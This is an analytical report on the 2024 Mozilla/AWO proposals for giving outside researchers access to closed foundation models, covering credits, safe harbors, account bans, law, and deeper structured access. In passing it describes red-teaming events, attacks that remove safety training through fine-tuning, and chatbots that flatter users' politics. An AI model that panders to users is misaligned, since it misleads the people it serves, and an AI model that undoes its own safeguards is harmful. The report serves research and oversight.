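# Researcher access to closed foundation models: the 2024 proposals by Mozilla and AWO

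## What the report examined and what it found

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many general tasks, such as writing text or generating images, and on which companies build other products. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the model as they like. Others keep the weights secret, and outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's own interface. This may be a chatbot or an API, which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its outputs. The developer can charge for the interface, limit it, change the system behind it or shut a user out, so in practice it also decides who may study the model and how closely.

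In October 2024 Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report it had commissioned from the data rights agency AWO. Harrington and Vermeulen did most of their research in March and April 2024 and updated their survey of companies and policies that August. They combined desk research with interviews of researchers familiar with foundation models or access programs, but do not state how many people they interviewed. Mozilla presented the report alongside an Open Markets Institute study of competition in AI, and drew on both to argue that a few powerful corporations should not determine the technology's future.

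The report covers six developers and their models: OpenAI (GPT-4), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Cohere (Command), Inflection (Pi) and Midjourney (its image generator). Harrington and Vermeulen chose them because each had some form of researcher access or some channel for reporting harms, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They left out Meta's Llama 2 because anyone could download its weights and use it without going through a company interface. They judged the developers against a voluntary commitment to help third parties discover and report vulnerabilities, which leading developers first made to the White House in July 2023.

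The report defines an external researcher as anyone outside the developer's staff who studies a model, either not for profit or for a recognized public-interest mission. EU law is narrower. The copyright directive and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, require a researcher to belong to a university, institute or other body whose primary goal is research or teaching. That requirement may exclude people at organizations that also do advocacy, where researchers on social impact are especially likely to work.

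Some outside researchers evaluate a model's safety or security, often by sending it a great many prompts. Some do red teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or produce prohibited output in order to find its flaws. Others audit deployed systems for fairness or performance, or study the effects on users and workers. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that outsiders notice what an in-house team overlooks because it is familiar with its own design, and that they can check a company's claims.

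### Access in 2024

Few outsiders saw a model before its release. OpenAI let 50 outsiders test GPT-4 in advance, on subjects including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. Anthropic gave early access to Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research group, and Inflection commissioned biosecurity experts and mental health professionals. Harrington and Vermeulen found too little public information to tell whether Google, Cohere or Midjourney did anything similar.

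After a model's release, most outside research used the commercial API, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had programs to subsidize it. Anthropic's grant provided $1,000 in API credits but did not exempt researchers from its usage policy or allow them to fine-tune the model (train it further). Larger sums went to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that distributes donated credits and computing power to researchers in the United States. OpenAI pledged up to $1.25 million in credits, $1 million of it for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits and access to models such as GPT-4. Anthropic offered credits to ten researchers for projects related to climate change, but excluded research on Claude itself.

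The widest access came at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023, where 2,244 people used secured laptops to attack models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and others. The companies supplied special APIs with high rate limits (caps on how much a user may send in a given time), and nobody lost access for an inappropriate prompt. Developers could therefore open their models to adversarial testing by the public, at least for one event. In ordinary use, red teamers risked having their accounts suspended, and some feared lawsuits because the law was unclear. Researchers often could not access the filters around the deployed product or the model's base version, which lacks some of the safety training. No leading developer gave access to its training data.

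### The gatekeeper charge

Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that developers act as gatekeepers, free to favor research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. OpenAI and Cohere told applicants which topics interested them most. Applicants had to submit a research plan and a personal profile, which lets a company pass over an awkward project. OpenAI acknowledged that its group of GPT-4 testers was skewed toward English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK, and later recruited more widely. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and found backlogs that they attributed partly to understaffing. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had voluntary agreements to test models before deployment, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released new models without giving it access. Google and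 Anthropic later allowed it some tests.

This evidence shows more clearly that developers could exclude inconvenient research than that they did. Harrington and Vermeulen give no figures for acceptances and rejections, and they concede that asking for a research plan is reasonable. A company that recruits biosecurity experts may simply believe that the worst dangers are biological. The stronger evidence is that Anthropic excluded Claude from the NAIRR credits and that Midjourney repeatedly closed the accounts of researchers who were testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images. But Anthropic ran a separate credit program for safety research at the time, so Midjourney is the clearest example.

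The report has weaknesses. Its sample is small, with six companies and no Chinese developer. Much of its evidence on suspensions and selection comes from Longpre and colleagues, so the two works are not independent evidence on those points. The text and the annexes also disagree in places. In the text, Harrington and Vermeulen say that Inflection has a researcher API program and that Anthropic and Cohere offer bug bounties (cash rewards for reporting security flaws), but they record none of these in the annexes. They also cite Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive to support a statement about how Inflection chooses red teamers. The annexes are the safer source for what a particular company offered in 2024, since they mostly cite the companies' own pages.

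### The eight recommendations

Harrington and Vermeulen address the first seven to industry and the last to policymakers:

1. Give researchers subsidized API access.
2. Make content moderation and appeals transparent, with a fast track for researchers.
3. Adopt comprehensive safe harbor policies, which protect good-faith researchers from retaliation, and rules for disclosing flaws.
4. Label model versions clearly and keep them stable.
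5. Give researchers deeper access to models and internal data through a structured program.
6. Develop or enable crowdsourced data collection, including on usage.
7. Publish transparency reports.
8. Set up a structured access program under an independent body.

Any developer could adopt subsidized access, stable versions, donated usage data and transparency reports on its own, without a new institution. Their adoption is therefore a fair test of how far voluntary action has come since 2024.

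### Subsidized API access

The cost of an evaluation depends on its size. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives API prices from early 2025. GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $30 per million tokens of output, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. A token is a word or a piece of one. At those prices, a researcher who sends 10,000 prompts of 200 tokens each and receives answers of 500 tokens would pay $170 on GPT-4 and $81 on Claude. Most university groups can afford that. Monitoring GPT-4 with the same test every week for a year would cost $8,840, and more if the group repeats each test to see how much the answers vary.

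Harrington and Vermeulen ask for more than one-off grants. They want rate limits high enough for automated testing, awards across many fields, and support for long-term work such as monitoring. Either the developers or independent reviewers at a public body such as NAIRR could choose the recipients.

OpenAI now offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for twelve months on any of its publicly available models. It reviews applications once a quarter, and the credits arrive about four to six weeks after the review, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Someone who just misses a review can therefore wait more than four months, whereas the whole process took four to six weeks in 2024. Reviewers consider whether a proposal fits the program's research priorities. Recipients must follow the usage policies and must apply separately for higher rate limits. Eligibility is fairly generous,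 since nonprofits that conduct research can apply, including some that the EU's definition might exclude.

Anthropic still gives free credits for research on safety and alignment (roughly, on making models pursue the aims people intend), but not access to nonpublic or experimental models. The clearest advance is at Google, which had no program in 2024 and now invites faculty, staff and doctoral students to apply for credits and higher rate limits through *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that five of the 13 companies it studied disclosed giving credits to external researchers: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. OpenAI has a public application page but is not on that list, which suggests that the count reflects the standard of disclosure as much as whether a program exists.

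Scientists who want to use AI as a tool have been offered more than those who want to study the models themselves. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), OpenAI promised 100,000 researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. The offer consists of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, for tasks such as protein modeling and literature reviews. Large-scale testing of a model requires a different kind of access. Anthropic also has a separate credit program for scientific projects, with a focus on biology.

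Anthropic also pays outsiders to do safety research. More than 200 people have taken part in its fellows program since early 2025, and Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from it. This research adds to the field, but the fellows work with the company's mentors on the company's highest-priority questions, so the program doesn't address the charge that developers act as gatekeepers. The credit programs don't address it either, because the developer still picks the recipients in each one.

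### Stable and labeled model versions

A scientific result is more valuable if others can repeat it. This is straightforward with downloaded weights because the file stays the same. Solaiman and colleagues point out that models and versions behind an API can change without notice. A second team that gets a different result then cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake or the developer replaced the model.

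Filters make closed models even harder to study. OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and Google's Gemini both had a hidden component that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Anyone who measured bias in those pictures was measuring the combined effect of the model and the added words. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore want clear and stable versions of the filters and moderation systems as well as of the model. They found good practice at Google and Cohere in 2024. Google offered stable versions of Gemini and announced when it would withdraw each one, and Cohere's documentation explained how to see the exact version in use.

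Labeling is now common. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a change log, and that seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed a protocol for naming and retiring versions. The other six, Midjourney, Amazon, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, did not. Both indicators cover only the model, so a company can satisfy them while changing its filters every week. And once a developer withdraws a closed version, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

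### Usage data donated by users

Developers log prompts to catch abuse, but in 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the six developers they examined shared any information about usage trends. Researchers wanted this information to decide what to study and to advise policymakers. Privacy makes sharing it difficult, because people often discuss personal or commercially sensitive matters with chatbots and do not expect strangers to read the conversations.

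The report proposes collecting user data with consent. A developer could add a setting that lets users donate their data, either conversation by conversation or in aggregate. Alternatively, researchers could build a browser tool that copies the prompts and responses of volunteers, who could choose which projects to join. The news outlet The Markup had built a comparable tool, Citizen Browser. The advantage of a browser tool is that researchers hold the data themselves and can use it to check a company's figures. Harrington and Vermeulen note that, on social media, data from such independent tools proved more accurate and more current than what researchers received through a structured research API.

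Harrington and Vermeulen warn that surveys and interviews would probably miss malicious or embarrassing uses. Data donated through a browser tool would surely have the same bias, since a person who writes scams with a chatbot has little reason to install the tool. Donated data could show how ordinary people use a model for everyday tasks, but it would be a poor guide to misuse.

Companies have since begun to publish usage figures. Anthropic released an analysis of one million consumer conversations and another of the economic tasks people use Claude for, and Wan and colleagues call the company a leader in this respect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. The 2024 claim that developers share nothing is therefore out of date. Still, Wan and colleagues found that companies met an average of only 25% of the indicators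 on usage data, that Google and Meta met none, and that no company gave detailed statistics on use of its main model. Companies also choose which figures to release, and without donated data outsiders have little to check them against.

### Transparency reports

Researchers can't learn some things about a developer from its model's outputs, such as how much energy training took or how often the company suspends researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen ask for regular reports on content moderation and appeals, usage trends, environmental impact and labor in the supply chain. They particularly want figures on moderation actions against registered researchers, and the reasons for them, so that the research community can put pressure on a company that obstructs legitimate work. They name the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the reports that the Digital Services Act requires of online platforms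 as possible templates.

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled the index since 2023. They give a company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses about the resources used to build its model, the model itself, and the model's distribution and use. In 2025, seven companies submitted reports, and the team gathered public information on six more. Two people scored every item separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and each company could then contest its result.

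The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Of the developers in the Mozilla report, Anthropic scored 46 in 2025 (down five points from 2024), Google 41 (down six) and OpenAI 35 (down 14), while Midjourney tied with xAI for last place at 14. Cohere declined to take part, and Inflection was not scored.

The test became harder, so these falls do not directly measure a loss of openness. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and stopped giving points for vague disclosures. Companies' conduct is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% a year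 later.

The index is also an imperfect model for the reports Harrington and Vermeulen have in mind. They acknowledge a 2023 critique by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, who argued that it counted commercial documentation as transparency and encouraged companies to pursue higher scores. The stricter indicators of 2025 partly address that objection. But in the same revision, Wan and colleagues replaced the items on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and hears appeals, which matter a good deal to a suspended researcher. On the index's environmental indicators, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and OpenAI disclosed none of the key information about the impact of building their models.

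Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, scored 72, so secrecy about weights does not explain the low scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, since no industry-wide incentive pushes them all the same way.

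## Protecting researchers from account bans and lawsuits

All six developers forbid using their models to produce harmful content, but a safety test often consists of asking for it. To find out whether a model will produce violent images, a researcher has to request some, usually many times. Those requests look just like an abuser's in the developer's logs. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI used automated classifiers and human reviewers to find violations in 2024, and could then warn the user, suspend the account or delete it.

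The best-documented case concerns Midjourney. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen published an article on the company's "visual plagiarism problem", meaning that its image generator tends to produce pictures that may infringe copyright. Longpre and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it made opening new accounts harder by blocking credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney had no API and no program for researchers, so they could get access only through an ordinary paid account. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this version of events comes from the side that was harmed. Neither his coauthors nor Harrington and Vermeulen give Midjourney's explanation.

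Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Suspensions may be uncommon. Harrington and Vermeulen think enforcement rates are quite low, and Longpre and colleagues call OpenAI's enforcement "often lax". The greater loss may be research that nobody attempts. Some researchers wait for others to go first, or choose milder topics. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some also worry about hurting their chances of a job at these companies. This evidence comes largely from informal conversations that Longpre and his co-authors had with each other and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone the risk deterred altogether.

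### Where the law leaves a tester

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorization, or to exceed authorized access in order to obtain information. It also lets companies sue for losses. Social media platforms have used it to threaten researchers who collected data in ways the platforms' terms forbade. If breaking a company's terms counted as exceeding authorized access, anyone who asked Midjourney for a picture its terms forbid could be violating the CFAA.

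Two court decisions make that reading hard to defend. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that researchers would not violate the CFAA by using fake accounts to test whether online algorithms discriminate. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated access as either permitted or not, so someone entitled to enter a database does not violate the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. The Court also limited the losses that count under the law to technological harm, such as corrupted files. Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that a person who sends ordinary prompts from a valid account has arguably broken only the terms of service. They still call the law unclear, because the Court did not decide whether a person must overcome a technical barrier to exceed authorized access. They also cite no ruling about someone who gets a model to produce prohibited content.

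On this reasoning, Southen faced little risk under the CFAA while his account was open, because he was allowed to access the service and generating images doesn't corrupt files. A researcher who returns through a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, since the company can argue that the ban revoked their access. *Sandvig* helps such a researcher, but it concerned fake accounts rather than a return after a ban.

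In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. That policy does not stop companies from suing. It also defines the protected work as testing for security flaws, which does not obviously include testing for bias or copying.

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Harrington and Vermeulen consider this a greater danger for those who test image generators such as Midjourney's. It is far from obvious that a filter on a model's output counts as such a measure, but companies have an incentive to argue that it does. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI tried to get the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT was hacking.

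Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study bias (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Supporters wanted it to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including tests for sexually explicit or infringing output, which would have included tests like Southen's. In October 2024 the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption because the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). The NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, had taken a different view.

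The Librarian of Congress accepted Perlmutter's advice. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian called section 1201 "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies and urged Congress to consider them. The rule also renewed an existing exemption for good-faith security research, which nobody had opposed. The Librarian refused the proposed exemption for AI research without finding that AI testing is illegal. If anything, Perlmutter's reasoning supports the view that the main obstacle is the company's control of accounts, and no copyright exemption would have reopened Southen's account. Exemptions last three years, so supporters can try again in the 2027 round.

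A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize attacks on information systems. It acknowledges that outside security testing can serve the public, but only suggests that states provide legal ways to detect and report flaws. Campaigners sought a full safe harbor in the later Cyber Resilience Act, but got only non-binding recitals that encourage states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability. Testers in Europe may therefore face different rules in each country. Harrington and Vermeulen also say it is unclear whether someone whose prompt produces a copyrighted work shares liability with the developer.

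Researchers worry less about data protection law, because most research on foundation models involves no personal data. The exception is a test that makes a model leak personal information from its training data, since the researcher then holds that information and may be legally responsible for it.

### Keeping the account open

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company agrees not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to penalize their accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. Harrington and Vermeulen base their second and third recommendations on this scheme, which they credit to Longpre and colleagues.

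Under the second recommendation, a company would give users the reasons for any action against their accounts. Independent reviewers would judge appeals by published criteria and within a guaranteed time. Researchers would have a fast track, for instance if they prove that they belong to a research organization. The company would also publish the outcomes.

To help reviewers tell researchers from abusers, Longpre and colleagues suggest advance registration:

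1. Before testing, the researcher files a form with their name, affiliation, API key, colleagues and timeline, and lists the prohibited topics the project will touch.
2. If the company's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a form. If there is none, they may suspend the account as usual.
3. If there is one, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the violations match the stated topics and dates, and that nothing suggests a breach of the disclosure rules.
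4. If they still have concerns, they may suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the project's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, who decides within a fixed period such as 30 days. The company can ask the institution to confirm that it stands by the work.

With a statement of reasons from Midjourney, Southen would have known which rule he had broken and could have contested the decision. If he had registered, staff could have seen that his requests for copyrighted characters were part of a declared project. But Southen appears on the paper without an institutional affiliation, so he would have failed the check in step 3 unless a recognized organization had vouched for him. Harrington and Vermeulen define external researchers broadly enough to include an independent artist working in the public interest, but the fast track they suggest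 also relies on affiliation. Neither proposal would have entitled him to a refund.

A company also learns from registration that someone is about to investigate it, and could adjust its filters before the test begins. Longpre and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to promise not to limit research on the grounds that it might harm their interests. They also offer an alternative in which universities or nonprofits authorize their own researchers, each with their own API key, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. To take part, Midjourney would first have had to build an API. Longpre and colleagues also concede that a company could choose very few partners or leave out its critics.

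### The promise not to sue

The third recommendation is a public safe harbor for safety research as well as security research. Most existing policies protected people who looked for ways into accounts or data, but not those who tested for hate speech, misinformation or other output that the usage policy bans. Longpre and colleagues draft a promise that the company would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of service that prohibit the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

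In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A legal safe harbor would have removed that threat from Southen's tests, but it would not have kept his account open. Neither work reports a lawsuit by Midjourney, so the account was what he lost. The safe harbor also would not have bound the film studios or other owners of the characters in his pictures. Its confidentiality period might have delayed his article by three months. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals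 could exploit before the company closes it, but much less sense when the flaw is that a product copies other people's work.

A company can waive only its own claims. In some countries, knowingly generating certain images is a crime, even for a test, and no developer can authorize it. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

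AWO's main addition is a set of recommendations for Europe, since the earlier proposal deals with US law. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that EU member states, like the US Justice Department, publish policies against prosecuting good-faith safety research. They want official guidance on whether safety evaluations and independent data collection break the law, and they propose the EU-US Trade and Technology Council as a forum for agreeing on a single safe harbor for the EU and the US. They also call for more research into the legal risks, drawing on the experience of hackers and people who study social media.

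### Abuse, good faith and self-interest

A developer might fear that abusers will call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which the person must be able to justify afterwards, in court if necessary. Someone who used the output for fraud, or never reported the flaw, would get no protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can wait for the facts, but less well for account bans, because the company has to decide while the person is still sending prompts. Registration would deter most impostors, but a registered researcher could still misuse what the model produces.

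The harm from a mistake also varies widely. If Midjourney had wrongly left an account open, its user might have made more infringing pictures. Wrongly trusting someone to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons could do far more harm, so a developer could reasonably require stricter checks for that work. Longpre and colleagues admit that their proposal needs to engage more with counterarguments and needs more evidence on these trade-offs.

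The harder problem is who decides what good faith means. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher could not know in advance whether the protection would hold if the results embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues consider denying companies this power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, similarly advises companies and researchers to settle disagreements together or, failing that, to follow common standards. It also opposes withdrawing protection retroactively. But two parties who disagree about good faith may well disagree about the standards too. A company in Midjourney's position could say that an artist who tests for copying only wants to help other artists sue. Without an independent reviewer, the artist could dispute that only in court.

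A promise from the company under criticism has some value, because a developer that has publicly authorized testing would struggle to argue that a tester who followed the rules had no authorization. But the developer writes the promise, can draw it narrowly and need not make one at all, and Midjourney had not made one. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, observe that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urges policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority. Harrington and Vermeulen do not propose a statute for this purpose, which leaves their third recommendation weakest against the companies least willing to cooperate. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains some protections for evaluators,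 which a later section covers.

### What developers offer

Harrington and Vermeulen's annexes record how little was settled in 2024. "Unclear" means that they found no public information that answered the question.

| Developer | Gives reasons for enforcement | Hears appeals | Safe harbor for security research | Safe harbor for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes, including CFAA and DMCA claims | Unclear |
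| Google | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Partial: Anthropic judges good faith | Unclear |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Midjourney | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Cohere | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Longpre and colleagues judge the companies more favorably on two points. They found evidence of an appeals process at Midjourney, which Harrington and Vermeulen could not verify. They also report that OpenAI read an early draft of their paper and, in January 2024, extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though its scope remained ambiguous. The word "academic" might again exclude an independent artist. Cohere allowed stress testing if users immediately reported any prohibited output, but promised no legal protection. Google's bounty program covered flaws such as model theft and training data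 extraction, but had no safe harbor statement. Google directed reports of prohibited or infringing output to separate channels.

OpenAI's public invitation was still focused on security in June 2026. The company asked "hackers acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, and offered rewards through its bounty program. Someone who tests for bias or copying cannot tell from that invitation alone whether they are protected.

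The clearest advance is a standard safe harbor text for AI research that any company can adopt, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to extend protections similar to those in the Justice Department's 2022 policy to fields such as AI safety. HackerOne says the text aligns with several proposals, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on how third parties should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI.

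A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service. It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to speak up on request if someone else sues. These promises are close to the legal ones that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024. But the statement does not mention suspending accounts, appeals or restoring accounts. A researcher could argue that a company may not suspend an account for breaking terms the company has waived, but would have no set procedure for getting the account back.

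The statement might not have covered Southen's work, because it protects research whose results serve mainly to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users. Tests for copying mostly protect artists, who may not be users. Longpre and colleagues wanted to cover all output that a usage policy prohibits, which would have included infringing pictures.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch the AI safe harbor off, which makes a quiet withdrawal harder. The launch announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but does not name any company that has adopted the AI safe harbor.

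## Controlled access to models and internal data

Researchers with free credits and a promise of legal protection still see only what the developer's interface returns, which is not enough to answer many research questions. In their fifth recommendation, Harrington and Vermeulen call for structured access, in which vetted researchers work with selected parts of a model or with internal data under technical and contractual controls. Their eighth recommendation is that developers should not choose which researchers get access.

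### What different research needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. A researcher might suspect that a chatbot answers differently when users say they are liberal or conservative. What the researcher can find out depends on their access.

Researchers can test a model for sycophancy with black-box access, which lets them only send prompts and read the answers. They send the same question many times, changing only the user's stated politics, and check whether the answers differ. This can reveal examples of sycophancy, but it can't show that the model is free of it, because a prompt nobody tried might still trigger it.

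A language model writes by giving every possible next token a score, or logit, and converting the scores into probabilities. Researchers who can see these values can measure how much the user's politics changes the odds of a particular answer, even when the final wording stays the same. If they can also fine-tune the model, they can test whether a little extra training brings back behavior the developer had trained out. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. In 2024 many developers' APIs allowed some fine-tuning, and OpenAI's also returned the top five logits.

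With the base model, which lacks some of the safety training, the researcher can investigate whether the sycophancy was there from the start or developed because later training rewarded answers that people liked to hear. Harrington and Vermeulen cite *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that lists the base model among the minimum requirements for evaluations. The other requirements are fine-tuning, the separate components of the deployed system, background information, outside data on the model's effects, and model families (related models that differ in one respect, such as size).

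White-box access covers a model's weights and its activations, the values it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. A researcher can test whether the activations represent a user's politics at all by training a simple classifier to guess those politics from them. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues argue, that is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any set of prompts could provide. White-box access also lets researchers calculate which changes to an input would make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error.

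Researchers can use training data and internal documents to find the causes of a model's behavior, such as whether the people who rated its answers during training mostly shared one political outlook. They can also find more serious problems. Audits of LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train some foundation models, found racist content and images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders could not run the same check on the training data of a leading closed model.

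In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to measure how much these limits matter by coding 66 safety papers published since 2020 and interviewing 12 researchers. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how a model works inside) relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 on evaluation. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access had largely determined which projects they pursued. The sample stops in April 2023 and probably overstates industry's share of the field, because it was built outward from the publications of five AI organizations. Bucknall and Trager also found that prompting was enough for many evaluations at the time, which makes Anderljung and colleagues' minimum look demanding.

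Researchers could study open models instead. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model. But Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had, and one called the best downloadable models "maybe borderline viable". That objection weakens as open models improve, but even then, tests on an open model cannot establish whether a company's claims about its own product are true.

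### Three secure environments

Harrington and Vermeulen suggest three ways to provide deeper access: an API built for researchers, a system that runs researchers' queries, and a terminal on the developer's premises. For the research API they adopt five minimum features from Bucknall and Trager:

1. Information about the model, including its version, size, fine-tuning and pretraining data.
2. Output logits, and a choice of methods for picking the next token.
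3. Stable versions that stay available after newer models come out.
4. Fine-tuning.
5. Access to model families.

The fifth feature could include the base model. But Bucknall and Trager left out the ability to inspect or change a model's internals, because the internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Their API would therefore not support the classifier test for sycophancy. They would also share some model information only with the most trusted researchers, who might be unable to publish results that depend on it.

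Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might serve a slightly different model through a research API than the one the public uses. They advise anyone testing the safety of a deployed product to use the commercial API or the public interface. *Trust from afar*, a study of how to detect altered models remotely, confirms that users can't verify which model is answering through API access alone. In tests on GPT-2, a small, old model, well-chosen prompts exposed some substitutions with a single query. But the method requires a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

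The query system comes from Andrew Trask and colleagues at OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* sets out the general procedure. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot registers the politics of its real users:

1. The developer loads the model and its conversation logs onto a server. It also prepares a mock model and a mock log, which have the same structure but invented contents.
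2. The auditor downloads the mock versions and writes a program for them. The program finds conversations in which users mention their politics, records the model's activations, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. It returns only the percentage of correct guesses.
3. The auditor tries the program on the mock versions. The result is meaningless, but it shows that the code works.
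4. The developer reads the code, checks that nothing else will leave the server, and runs it on the real model and log.
5. The auditor downloads the percentage.

If the test conversations come from equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a result near 50% is no better than guessing. A result of 90% would show that the model detects users' politics, but not that this changes its answers. In either case, the auditor sees no weights, activations or private conversations.

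This system is more flexible than an ordinary API, which supports only the queries its designers anticipated. But the developer sees every query in advance and can refuse to run the code. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should decide whether a developer's objection to a request is valid. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the program on the real model.

On-site access gives an auditor the most freedom, since they can follow up an unexpected result immediately. OpenMined compares it to the US government's secure research data centers, where approved researchers leave their electronics outside and staff review their work before releasing any results. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Travel and supervision make on-site access expensive. Harrington and Vermeulen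 think it may have to be limited to certified auditors under strict confidentiality agreements, which would suit a formal audit better than a doctoral project.

### Who chooses the researchers

If a developer picks who can use its research API, it still controls who can study its models, however well the API is designed. Harrington and Vermeulen want an independent body to vet researchers, distribute subsidized credits and authorize access to models and data, including before release. They describe several voluntary versions.

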